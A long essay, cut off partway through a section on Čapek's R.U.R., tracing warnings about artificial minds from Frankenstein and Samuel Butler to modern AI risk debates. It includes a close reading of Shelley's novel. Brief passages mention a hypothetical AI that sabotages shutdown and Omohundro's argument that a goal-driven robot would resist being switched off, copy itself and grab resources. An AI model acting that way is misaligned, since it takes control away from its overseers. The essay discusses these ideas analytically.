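# Literary and Public Warnings about Artificial Minds, from Frankenstein to Today's AI Leaders, and Their Influence on the Debate about AI Risk

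## What have people warned about when they warned about artificial minds?

For about two centuries, novelists, essayists and scientists have warned that people might make minds that harm, replace or weaken them. The warnings run from Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) to recent public statements by the leaders of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). The people who gave these warnings feared quite different things, which is easy to miss, partly because the same few images illustrate all of them. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a write-up of four expert workshops from 2017 and 2018, reports that many British news outlets use the Terminator, the killer robot of the film series, when they discuss AI safety.

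### The basic terms

An *artificial mind* is anything made, whether of flesh, metal or software, that perceives, reasons and acts on its own. The term has to be broader than "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three other researchers coined in 1955, because some of the most famous warnings concern living creatures. According to Reviews in History, the essay collection *AI Narratives* uses the definition "any machine that is imagined as intelligent", which, read strictly, excludes Frankenstein's creature.

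*AI risk* is the possibility of serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from misuse (a criminal uses a system to write malicious software), accident (a hospital's system recommends the wrong dose) or loss of human control (a system keeps acting in ways its operators cannot stop). An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI risks are not existential. A biased hiring program, for example, can seriously harm thousands of people without threatening the species.

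*Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every human at chess doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. *Misalignment* is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Either can exist without the other. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned it high ratings in training is misaligned but mostly a nuisance, and a superintelligence might in principle not be misaligned at all. The best-known arguments for existential risk from AI concern a system that has the wrong goal and is too capable for anyone to stop.

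### Before the warnings

People imagined artificial minds long before they warned about them. In the *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, golden handmaidens with understanding, speech and strength help the god Hephaestus at his forge. In the *Argonautica*, from the third century BCE, the bronze giant Talos patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. In *The automaton chronicles*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2018) read these figures as fairly simple hopes for a servant who always obeys and a soldier who never tires.

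The stories become darker in the Middle Ages, with rumours that Roger Bacon and other scholars had built a bronze head that could answer any question. In these tales the head is eventually destroyed, sometimes by people who mistrust it. In 1816 E. T. A. Hoffmann published "The Sandman", whose hero falls in love with a woman, discovers that she is an automaton and kills himself. None of the machines in these stories turns against its maker.

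### Four story patterns

Four patterns cover most of the warnings that have mattered to the debate about AI.

- In a *revolt*, a created mind turns on its maker. The robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave the world the word "robot", rebel against their creators and destroy them.
- In a *replacement*, machines outcompete humanity and take its place. Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", in a newspaper piece that *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes at length.
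- In a *misread command*, a servant or charm does exactly what someone asked and not what that person wanted. King Midas wishes that everything he touches may turn to gold, and his dinner turns to gold.
- In *comfortable dependence*, people give up freedom or ability because a technical system keeps them content. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), humanity relies on a vast machine and worships it until it breaks down.

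These claims depend on different assumptions. A revolt requires a machine with aims opposed to its maker's and the power to act on them. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that a created being must turn on its creator. Replacement requires only that machines keep improving and people keep building them; the machines need not be hostile. In the case of a misread command, the machine obeys, and the fault lies in the order. Comfortable dependence doesn't require an artificial mind. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) fits the pattern, though it has hardly any thinking machines.

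Evidence for one of these four warnings is therefore not evidence for the others. If a laboratory found that its AI system sabotages attempts to switch it off, that would be relevant to the warning about revolt, but not to whether office workers forget how to write once software writes for them. A finding that pilots fly worse by hand after years of using autopilot would support the warning about comfortable dependence, but none of the other three. The remedies differ too. A reliable off-switch is a good answer to a revolt, but it does little about dependence, because people who are content with the system won't want to switch it off.

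The patterns can look alike from the outside, which makes the sorting harder in practice. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design: it would resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. An onlooker would call that a revolt. On Omohundro's account the robot has no quarrel with anybody. Its designers gave it a goal, and the rest follows from pursuing the goal, which puts the case much nearer to Midas than to *R.U.R.*

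### Cave and Dihal's study of 300 works

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), the best-known attempt to map the whole field, sorts it differently. It surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and arranges its findings in four pairs, each made of a hope and a parallel fear. The table follows the plainer restatement in Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots*.

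| Hope | Fear | How the hope turns into the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity | In pursuit of a longer life, a person becomes more machine than human and loses their identity |
| Ease: machines take over the drudgery | Obsolescence | Freedom from work becomes being out of work |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to each other |
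| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising | That power turns on its owners |

In this scheme, control determines which side of a pair comes about. In the last pair, the simplest case, a clever weapon means dominance as long as its owners command it and uprising once they don't. In the second pair, control seems to mean something different. A worker who chooses which tasks to hand to a machine gets ease, while one whose employer makes the choice may get obsolescence, even though the machine is equally obedient in both cases. "Control" can therefore mean control over a machine or over the people who own it, and a warning about one is not automatically a warning about the other.

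An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society workshops, gives some independent support for the emphasis on control. Control, or its loss, kept recurring in films about AI. In the earlier article, Cave and Dihal attribute the way the hopes so reliably sour to people wanting machines "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal makes the same point in a lecture, saying that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil these hopes would also let it choose not to.

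The four pairs and the four story patterns overlap only in part. Uprising is the same as revolt, and alienation is close to comfortable dependence. Obsolescence is related to replacement, though losing a job is different from losing the planet. None of the pairs covers the misread command, which is a real gap because scientists later made so much of it, and none of the patterns matches inhumanity.

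The meanings of such labels also shift easily. When Cave and colleagues turned the eight themes into statements for a survey of the British public, "uprising" became the statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. That statement doesn't mention a revolt, so a respondent could agree with it while imagining humans being quietly replaced. Their statement for obsolescence mixed jobs with relationships and socialising, which they acknowledge was an oversight.

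The 300 works are a selection of fiction and nonfiction from Anglophone Western writing. Nobody has a complete catalogue of imagined machines to sample at random, so the selection reflects its compilers' judgement. It can show that certain hopes and fears recur and that one scheme fits both novels and nonfiction, but not what share of all stories is frightening, how many people read or believed them, or whether any of the fears is correct.

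Surveys of different works can rank different fears first. Cave and Dihal, in their 2018 article, call rebellion the most potent fear about AI. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, finds that the most prominent theme is displacement, in which machines become the dominant intelligent species. It also finds that most of the writers thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines inevitable. Both surveys can be right about the works they cover. The categories are also a matter of choice. Daniel Chandler, in *Imagining Futures, Dramatizing Fears*, a web guide from the 1990s, sorts the portrayal of technology in literature and film under the fears of knowing too much, losing control, losing our souls and being supplanted.

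A count of AI revolts in English-language stories is also weak evidence that people everywhere fear a revolt. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) observes that most research on AI narratives has sorted stories into types, especially stories from the English-speaking world. The exception the Royal Society gives is Japan, where fiction shows AI less as a slave or servant and more often as a friend or tool. Its example is Astro Boy, the friendly robot of a manga series that ran from 1952 to 1968.

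Dystopias are also easier to write well than utopias, because conflict makes a story interesting and a perfect world has little of it. Some of the gloom in any sample of fiction therefore comes from the need to hold readers' interest and has no bearing on what machines will do.

Scholars also disagree about whether these stories are about machines at all. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar who helped lead the Cambridge research on AI narratives, calls them a body of thought experiments and "an important dataset" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. Heffernan (2023) argues in *Orga is not Mecha* that reading fiction literally has done real damage. This is a reasonable objection to any table that sorts stories into hopes and fears. A play about artificial workers who rise up may have been about human workers for its author and first audience, and listing it under "uprising" assumes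 that it was about machines.

### Three meanings of "influence"

Cave and Dihal also argue that these perceptions, however detached from the real technology, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. They may well be right, but a survey of stories cannot establish that, and "influence" can mean at least three things.

The weakest evidence of a text's influence is that somebody cites it. A citation is easy to prove, but the person citing the text may agree with it, disagree with it or just want a lively opening. Dihal points out that Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules that govern the robots in his stories, turned up in a 100-page report for the US Navy. She found this "slightly terrifying", since the laws are a storytelling device and there would be no story if they worked.

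A text may also change what somebody believes or cares about. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that after he read Asimov's story "Runaround" in 1942 he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". His testimony is good evidence, but it was published fifty years later, and we can't know whether he would have developed the same interest without the story. For the general public, survey experiments provide better evidence, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts or questions and compare their answers.

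It is hardest to show that a text changed a decision, such as a law, a budget or the design of a product, because that requires some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. The Royal Society offers a parallel from nuclear power, where some workshop participants said that public fear had helped to build safety into the industry's culture. It may have, but the accidents at Windscale in 1957 and Chernobyl in 1986 would have drawn attention to safety even without stories.

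None of the three guarantees the next. A legislator can quote *The Terminator* and still vote as she would have anyway. A novel can shift what millions of people believe without changing any law. A book can also influence an official who never mentions it.

### The main works and statements by date

- 1818: Mary Shelley, *Frankenstein*
- 1863: Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines", followed in 1872 by his novel *Erewhon*
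- 1909: E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops"
- 1920: Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.*
- 1932: Aldous Huxley, *Brave New World*
- 1942: Isaac Asimov, "Runaround", the first story to set out his laws of robotics
- 1951: Alan Turing tells an audience to expect that machines will at some stage take control
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warns in the journal *Science* about machines that pursue a purpose nobody really wanted
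- 1965: I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the source of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid run of improvement
- 1968 and 1984: the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*
- 2014: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a newspaper article on AI by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek
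- 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war

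## What does Frankenstein warn against?

*Frankenstein* is usually the first example people give of a creation revolting against its maker. The ending fits, since the creature ruins the man who made him, but the rest of the story fits less well. The creature spends much of it asking for company, and his maker spends nearly all of it keeping quiet about what he has done. Readers have taken at least four warnings from the book: that some knowledge is better left alone, that a maker owes care to what he makes, that dangerous work shouldn't go on in secret, and that nobody should make a dangerous being that can multiply. These warnings lead to different advice. Someone who accepts the first would close the laboratory, while someone who accepts the second might keep it open and provide care for whatever is made there.

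Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* came out in 1818 in three volumes, so "I.III" below means the third chapter of the first volume. The revised edition of 1831 numbers its chapters from 1 to 24 and splits the first chapter in two, which makes I.III chapter 4.

### The plot

Robert Walton, a polar explorer, tells the story in letters to his sister. He has taken the dying Victor Frankenstein off the ice and writes down what Victor tells him. Victor's account includes a long speech by the creature, and nobody in the book is a neutral witness.

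As a student at Ingolstadt, Victor discovers how to give life to dead matter and tells no one (I.III). He works in a solitary room at the top of the house, with material from charnel houses, a dissecting room and a slaughterhouse, and neglects his family's letters. He considers starting with a simpler organism but decides against it. Small parts slow him down, so to save time he gives the creature its terrifying size, about eight feet tall.

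One night in November the creature opens his eyes, and Victor runs out of the room because he can't bear the sight (I.IV). The creature comes to Victor's bedside, mutters something and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs again. When Victor finds his rooms empty the next morning, he claps his hands for joy and doesn't try to find out where the creature has gone.

Nearly two years later, Victor's young brother William is strangled. In a flash of lightning, Victor glimpses the creature near where William died and is convinced that the creature killed him, but he decides to say nothing because people would think he was mad (I.VI). A court convicts Justine Moritz, a family servant, of the murder, and she is executed (I.VII).

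The creature then finds Victor on a glacier above Chamonix and asks him to listen to his story (II.II), which takes up the next six chapters. He woke knowing nothing and learned to tend a fire. After villagers stoned him, he fled and hid in a hovel built against a cottage (II.III). Through a chink in the wall he watched the De Lacey family, a blind old man with a grown son and daughter, and learned words by listening to them. He stole their food until he saw that they were going hungry, and then left firewood for them at night (II.IV). When the son, Felix, taught a foreign guest to read, the creature followed the lessons from the hovel (II.V). Later he found three books in the wood: *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. He took *Paradise Lost* for a true history and compared himself first with Adam and then with Satan. He also read the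 laboratory journal in which Victor described the creature's body with disgust (II.VII).

The creature waited until the old man was alone to speak to him, and the conversation went well until the others came home. Felix beat him with a stick. The family abandoned the cottage, and the creature burned it down. On his way to Geneva he pulled a drowning girl out of a river, and a man who was probably her companion shot him. Near Geneva he grabbed William, hoping that a child so young would not be prejudiced against him and might grow up as his friend. William screamed and said that his father was M. Frankenstein. The creature strangled him, took a portrait from the boy's neck, and planted it on Justine (II.VIII).

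The creature now wants a mate as ugly as himself, and promises to take her to the wilds of South America and never trouble anyone again. Victor agrees (II.IX). He is well advanced in the work, on one of the Orkney islands, when he thinks about what a second creature might do and tears her to pieces while the first watches through the window (III.III). The creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and then Victor's bride, Elizabeth, on their wedding night (III.VI). Victor pursues him into the Arctic and dies on Walton's ship. The creature appears over the body, full of remorse, and says that he will burn himself to death in the far north.

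### Could Victor have done otherwise?

In their annotated edition of Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, students and staff of Marymount University argue that Victor's own hubris is to blame in the 1818 text, while in the 1831 text he is at the mercy of fate or chance. Much in the novel supports this. In the 1818 text, Victor keeps pointing to moments when things could have gone differently. He was reading the old alchemists at thirteen, and he thinks he might never have had his fatal idea if his father had explained why they were out of date instead of just calling the book "sad trash" (I.I). He also says that he gave the creature life "negligently" (II.II). In the 1831 text, he looks back on his failed attempt to give up science and says "Destiny was too potent".

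But the difference is one of degree. The Victor of 1818 already says that natural philosophy regulated his fate, and he tells Walton that nothing can alter his destiny. In both editions, Victor talks of fate while explaining a disaster he caused, and people in that position often conclude that it was unavoidable, so his view is not necessarily Shelley's.

In the 1831 edition, Victor also recalls that his parents felt deeply what they owed to the being to whom they had given life, and that they could direct him to happiness or misery, depending on how they did their duty. The 1818 edition says only that they were tender and attentive. Although the later Victor has more excuses, this passage gives the reader a clearer standard to judge him by, because it shows that when he ran away from the creature, he knew from his own childhood what a maker owes.

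### Forbidden knowledge

Victor himself warns against the pursuit of knowledge. He refuses to tell Walton his secret and asks him to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge" (I.III). The subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, suggests the same warning, since Zeus punished Prometheus for stealing fire for mankind. The warning is stronger in the 1831 edition, where Walton declares that one man's life would be a small sacrifice for the knowledge he seeks. Victor groans and offers his story as a moral. In the 1818 edition, Victor isn't sure that his story will be of any use to Walton.

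Victor's conduct is poor support for his warning. When Walton's sailors, surrounded by ice, ask to turn back, the dying Victor calls them cowards and urges them to go on for glory and the benefit of mankind. In almost his last words, he advises Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, but then takes it back, saying that he has failed, "yet another may succeed". This suggests he did not think the knowledge itself was the trouble.

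Victor's rule in I.III applies to every pursuit, not just science. He says a pursuit is wrong if it weakens a person's affections, and his examples are the enslavement of Greece, Caesar's ambition and the conquest of Mexico and Peru. His chemistry teacher, Waldman, is one of the kindest people in the book. The preface also warns readers not to take the hero's opinions for the author's, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Shelley's Marymount editors, her husband Percy wrote the preface.

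### A maker's neglect

The creature gives a different explanation: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend" (II.II). The political theorist Eileen Hunt agrees, arguing that cruelty makes the monster. Much of the book supports her view. Shelley put Adam's complaint to God from *Paradise Lost*, that he never asked to be made, on the 1818 title page. Victor, who has every reason to make the creature look bad, admits that on the glacier he felt for the first time what a creator's duties were (II.II), and on his deathbed he says that he was bound to secure the creature's happiness as far as he could. De Lacey, who doesn't know he is talking to the creature, says that driving a man out can only make him desperate, even if he is a criminal (II.VII).

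The murders are harder to reconcile with this reading. The creature killed William about a minute after seizing him, just after the boy gave his surname. Justine had done the creature no harm. He framed her for the murder because she was pretty and would never smile at him, and he was rather pleased with his cleverness. At the end he doesn't claim that misery excuses any of this, and he calls himself a wretch who murdered "the lovely and the helpless".

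Justine's story also counts against the idea that misery alone makes a fiend. Her own mother couldn't endure her and treated her badly (I.V), and her confessor threatened her with hell until she confessed to a murder she hadn't committed (I.VII), yet she goes to her death comforting other people. Unlike the creature, she had somebody who loved her. The creature says something close to this in a more careful moment, when he blames his vices on "a forced solitude that I abhor" (II.IX).

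It also isn't clear that a better maker could have prevented the creature's solitude. The villagers, Felix and the man with the gun knew nothing of Victor. They attacked the creature because of how he looked, and presumably would have done so even if Victor had been a devoted parent. Victor's care would have given the creature one friend and perhaps an introduction to a few others. That might have been enough, since the creature says he would make peace with all of mankind for the sake of one kind being (II.IX). But the reader has only his word for this, as for his gathering firewood for the cottagers and saving the girl from drowning.

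### Secrecy

Measured by deaths, Victor's silence does more damage than his experiment. He can't bring himself to tell Clerval, who nurses him for months (I.V). He tells his family that Justine is innocent and that he knows the murderer, but he doesn't name him (I.VI). He promises to tell Elizabeth the day after their wedding, but the creature kills her on the wedding night.

Elizabeth's death is the clearest case. After the creature watches Victor destroy the mate he was making for it, it tells him, "I shall be with you on your wedding-night" (III.III). Victor assumes that he is the target, arms himself with pistols, and sends Elizabeth to bed alone while he searches the passages. Because Victor had destroyed the creature's bride, almost anyone he had told the story to would have seen that Elizabeth was in danger.

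Shelley also compares Victor with Walton, another ambitious man on a dangerous project. Unlike Victor, Walton has a crew who are in a position to object. They can see the ice, and some of their shipmates have already died, so they send a deputation to demand that he turn south once the ship is free. Walton hates the idea but agrees, and the ship turns back for England.

Still, the book gives little reason to think that the authorities would have handled the matter well. The Genevan court convicts an innocent woman. When Victor finally goes to a magistrate (III.VI), the man half believes him until asked to act, then objects that no one can chase an animal that crosses glaciers. The creature expects that people would arm themselves to destroy him if they knew he existed (II.II), and given how villagers have treated him, he is probably right. Telling Clerval or Elizabeth early would very likely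 have helped, but telling everyone might have started a war with the creature sooner.

Victor also keeps two secrets. He conceals that the creature exists and is dangerous, which leaves others defenceless, and only this secrecy leads to deaths. He also refuses to tell Walton how to make such a creature, so that nobody will repeat the experiment. The creature agrees with this refusal and wants his own remains burned so that no one can learn from them.

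### A race of devils

For most of the book the danger is to one family. It extends to mankind in a single passage, when Victor sits in his laboratory in the Orkneys and considers what might follow from making a second creature (III.III). He doesn't know what character she will have, and she might be far worse than the first. Her mate has sworn to leave Europe, but she may refuse "to comply with a compact made before her creation". The two may hate each other, or she may leave him, and he will then be angrier than before. If they get on, they will have children, and "a race of devils" may put the existence of the human species in doubt. Victor concludes that he has no right to endanger mankind for his own safety.

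Victor's fear that the creature and a mate could produce a race that threatens humanity is a warning about existential risk, published in 1818. It is a fairly careful one, because it rests on the size and permanence of the possible loss and doesn't require harm to be certain. Victor also makes a good point that the creature's promise to stay away from humans would not bind his mate, who had not made it. On his deathbed, he defends his decision to destroy her by saying that he had duties to the creature, but that his duties to his fellow humans involved more happiness and misery.

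But Victor's only evidence that the children would be devils is the one creature he has met, whom he abandoned at birth. He also never considers making a mate who couldn't have children, which would have removed the largest risk and still given the creature company. Clerval and Elizabeth die because of his refusal, and his father dies of the shock. To avoid a possible catastrophe in the far future, Victor endangers the people he loves. He decides in a fit of passion, with the creature grinning at him through the window, and though that is a poor way to make such a decision, he may still have been right.

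Of the four warnings, neglect and secrecy explain most of what happens in the novel. Fear of a new species explains one decision, though the most important one. The warning against forbidden knowledge appears mainly in what Victor says.

### How the creature lost his voice

Most people know a different version. Shelley's Marymount editors report that the first printing was only 500 copies, and far more people have probably seen the creature on stage or screen than have read the book.

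In 1823 a play called *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein* opened in London with a creature who couldn't speak. This removed his defence of himself. In the novel, readers learn about the firewood he gathered for the De Laceys and the beating he later received because he describes them, at length and eloquently. A mute creature can still look pitiful, but he can't accuse anyone. The play was left with the story of a man who did what he shouldn't have done, with his offence named in the title.

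George Canning, the foreign secretary, used the story the following year in a House of Commons debate on slavery to argue against immediate emancipation. Freeing an enslaved man at once, he said, would be like raising up the creature of a recent romance, with the strength of a man and the mind of a child. Shelley's creature reads Milton and Plutarch and argues his maker into a promise, so the comparison misrepresents the book as well as insulting enslaved people. It also reverses the novel's lesson. In the novel, the wrong is casting out a being who wanted to belong, whereas Canning warns against freeing him too soon and would keep him under control for longer. Victor takes a similar view when he complains of having "turned loose" a depraved wretch (I.VI).

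The 1931 film, with Boris Karloff, added a scene in which the scientist's assistant drops the healthy brain he was sent to steal and takes a criminal's instead. This makes the creature defective from the start, so how people treat him matters much less, though the film does show them tormenting him. As a warning to inventors, the film amounts to advice to check their materials. The change also fits the fear Asimov later called the Frankenstein complex, since a creature with a criminal's brain seems bound to go wrong. In the novel, the creature's character isn't fixed in advance, and he begins kindly, leaving firewood at people's doors.

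### Frankenstein and AI

Guillermo del Toro's film of the novel came out in 2025, during a public argument about AI, and interviewers asked him about the technology. He told NPR that he worried less about artificial intelligence than about natural stupidity, and that he had wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", who make something without considering the consequences. His focus on the makers rather than the machine is closer to the book than the usual headline about a monster that breaks loose.

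Parts of the comparison with AI hold up well. Victor makes the creature large because a bigger body is quicker to build, and people worry about AI companies making the same sort of choice. He plans in great detail how to make the creature, but not what to do once it is alive. His two secrets, what the creature did and how he made it, correspond to a real distinction in AI safety, since a company can tell the public that its system did something dangerous without publishing instructions for building another. The creature's education is also a fair match for AI training, because he forms his idea of himself from whatever writing he happens to find.

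The comparison breaks down because Victor works alone, while several AI companies are working on similar systems. Nobody else knows his method, and he wants glory, not money (I.I). He can end the work by destroying the second creature, and his secret is lost when he dies. The AI companies have staff, investors and published research, and each can say that the others would continue if it stopped. A more conscientious Victor at one company would help, but he couldn't solve the problem alone. Victor has no rivals, so the novel doesn't show how rivals might agree to stop.

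Software also multiplies differently from Frankenstein's creature, which makes the problem harder than the novel suggests. The creature needs a mate that only Victor can make, so Victor can prevent it from reproducing by refusing. But anyone who has the software's files and enough computers can run more copies.

The creature differs most from present AI systems in that we know he suffers. The novel's warning about neglect depends on this, because his suffering turns him against people. Nobody knows whether today's AI systems feel anything. Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing about loneliness, so a chatbot's claim to be lonely is poor evidence either way. If these systems do have feelings, the creature's complaint may apply to them directly. If they don't, how people treat them won't make them safe or vengeful, and a company that used the novel as a manual would look for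 the danger in the wrong place. Victor also owed it to William, Justine and Elizabeth to keep track of what he had made and to tell them it existed, and that duty doesn't depend on whether it had feelings.

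## Did the first writers on machine takeover mean it?

Victor Frankenstein feared a new species made of flesh, not machines. The best-known early argument that machines would replace humanity came forty-five years after *Frankenstein*, from Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later called it absurd. Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* gave the robot revolt its standard form, also complained about how people had interpreted his idea. Journalists now present both men as prophets of AI. Both may have been right even if they were joking or misunderstood, so their arguments are worth examining separately from their intentions.

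### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler was twenty-seven when *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863. He signed it "Cellarius". Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler, who admired it, had already defended it in the same paper. In the letter, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he applies the theory to engines. His argument has six steps:

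1. Machines descend from simpler machines, with modifications. The line runs from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and human use does the selecting that nature does among animals.
2. Machines improve much faster than animals and plants.
3. People keep making them more powerful and better at regulating themselves, and self-regulation will be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race".
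4. Machines still need people in order to reproduce, but they already help to make other machines, and people are eager to take this further.
5. Every day more people spend their lives tending machines.
6. Machines will therefore rule the world in the end, and the only question is when.

Butler draws two conclusions from this, and they don't fit together. The first is that we will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to us, and will probably be better off than we are now. He expects the machines to treat us kindly because they will need us to breed, feed and repair them. He also expects them to be our moral superiors, free of jealousy and greed. The second conclusion, a few sentences later, is that we must wage "war to the death" against every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he takes the objection as proof that our slavery has already begun, which leaves no way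 to disagree with him.

Butler doesn't explain in the letter why a well-kept pet would want to destroy a kind owner. He also seems to be enjoying himself when he remarks that nothing would please mankind more than a fertile union between two steam engines, and regrets that their courtship seems a long way off.

Two years later, back in England, Butler sent the paper a second article, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which opens with a glass of hot whisky. In it he says it is "a mistake" to treat machines as creatures that will triumph over mankind, as "a previous correspondent of this paper" (Butler himself) had done. He now argues that machines are extra limbs. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. This article is also a joke, but this time about who owns the machines. Because a rich man has more of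 these limbs than a poor one, Butler calls the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms in the world.

### What *Erewhon* adds

Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) is set in a country that destroyed its advanced machines about five hundred years earlier. The narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded people to do it.

Its fictional author makes a better case than Cellarius because he answers objections. He responds to the claim that machines aren't conscious by saying that a mollusc isn't very conscious either, and that the earth once had no conscious beings at all. He says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are changing. He answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by pointing out that red clover can't do so without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. He grants that no steam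 engine gives birth to another, but says that each of its parts comes from a machine that specialises in making that part. He also accepts that an engine runs only because its driver makes it run, but replies that the driver himself works only because his masters give him food and warmth.

The most important addition concerns dependence. According to the treatise, nearly everyone would be dead in six weeks without machines and the knowledge of how to make them. People also can't stop improving machines, because anyone who makes do with inferior ones falls behind his competitors. In this way "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The treatise also describes people who don't mind machines replacing humans as masters. They expect the change to be so gradual that no clash will ever come, and they think most of mankind will accept any arrangement that offers better food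 and clothing at a lower price.

The author has no real answer to these people. He says the thought of machines surpassing his descendants horrifies him as much as the thought that his remotest ancestors weren't human. But his argument that machines might become conscious relies on evolution, so his reason for acting contradicts his evidence of the danger. He would like to destroy the inventions of the past five hundred years but will settle for three hundred. His followers then fight a civil war against the machines' defenders, using the most advanced weapons they can get and inventing several new ones.

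Butler hints at how to read the treatise. In the chapter that introduces it, a professor publishes an article full of "plausible blunders", sets an examination on the subject, and fails every student who repeats them.

### "Obviously absurd"

Some reviewers thought the machine chapters made fun of Darwin. In his letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler apologised for the misunderstanding and called the takeover an "obviously absurd theory". He wrote that he had first worked it out for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and had put it in the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible". His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler. He hadn't named the book because he thought the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear and the joke was funnier without an explanation.

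He was more guarded in public. In the *Preface to Second Edition*, he describes the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and declines to say which book they were aimed at. The hint doesn't seem to have worked, since The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Butler, Samuel* still presents them as an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity.

Butler had reason to play the idea down in 1872, since he revered Darwin and didn't want to offend him. He had also rewritten the piece twice in nine years, which suggests he took the idea seriously, though people revise jokes too. The whisky article is better evidence that he didn't mean it, because he rejected the takeover there seven years earlier, before he had any reviewers to correct. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he recalls that his other view of machines led him to the theory in his later book *Life and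 Habit*, which he still thought "quite sound", but he makes no such claim for the takeover.

### Can a joke be a sound argument?

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whatever its author believed. But Butler's disclaimer means that nobody can cite him as a thoughtful Victorian who was worried about machines. It also suggests where to look for a flaw in his argument, since he says that the trick is in the analogy. For example, he claims in the original letter that we admit an engine is alive when we talk of "feeding" it, but we can use that word without admitting any such thing.

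The claim that machines improve faster than animals still stands without such wordplay. Machine designs also descend from earlier designs, but this supports Butler's argument less than it seems to, because people keep the designs that are useful to people. Farmers have bred sheep on the same principle for thousands of years without sheep gaining power over them. Tending something doesn't put it in charge either, as Butler presumably knew from his years of looking after sheep.

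The weakest part of the argument in 1863 was the idea that self-regulation could take the place of intellect. A good example of self-regulation then was the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The idea is much stronger now that software can hold a conversation and write programs. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in earnest when he predicted that machines would take control. But to rule people, even a very capable machine would also have to pursue aims of its own, or people would have to hand their decisions over to it.

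*Erewhon* gives a reason why people might hand over control to machines, and it is the part of Butler's case that holds up best. If every factory and army does better by relying on machines, and any that holds back loses to its rivals, all of them may come to depend on machines they can't give up, even though nobody chose that result and no machine is alive. This argument doesn't need the comparison with animals, but it shows only that people would depend on machines, not that machines would rule them. A modern city depends on its sewers, but they don't govern it, because the city can still decide where to put them. Whether any machine governs people depends on whether they keep that sort of choice, which Butler doesn't address.

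His hope of kind treatment is much shakier, because it depends on the machines needing us, and he says himself that this will last only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". Horses, his own example, did well while people needed their work, but the number of working horses collapsed once engines could replace them. His call for war would be justified only if no milder measure could work, and the letter doesn't consider any.

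### *R.U.R.*

Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920, and The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) dates the play's Prague premiere to 25 January 1921. Many writers disliked machines after the First World War. *Go to Hell Robots* (Trump, 2024) quotes a German poem of the period that includes the words "Down with technology, down with the machine!"

The initials R.U.R. stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a factory that makes artificial people and sells them worldwide. The factory makes their bodies from a synthetic substance that behaves like living matter. The robots look human and contain no metal. Čapek took their name from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs.

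Old Rossum, the inventor, wanted to create a man to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum wanted something to sell, so he simplified the design by leaving out whatever a worker could do without. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes what Čapek said of him in London's *Saturday Review*: "He is not concerned to prove, but to manufacture." A robot does the work of two and a half men. Harry Domin, the general manager, sincerely believes that cheap robots will end poverty and free everyone from work. Instead, people with nothing to do stop having children, and governments buy robots as soldiers.

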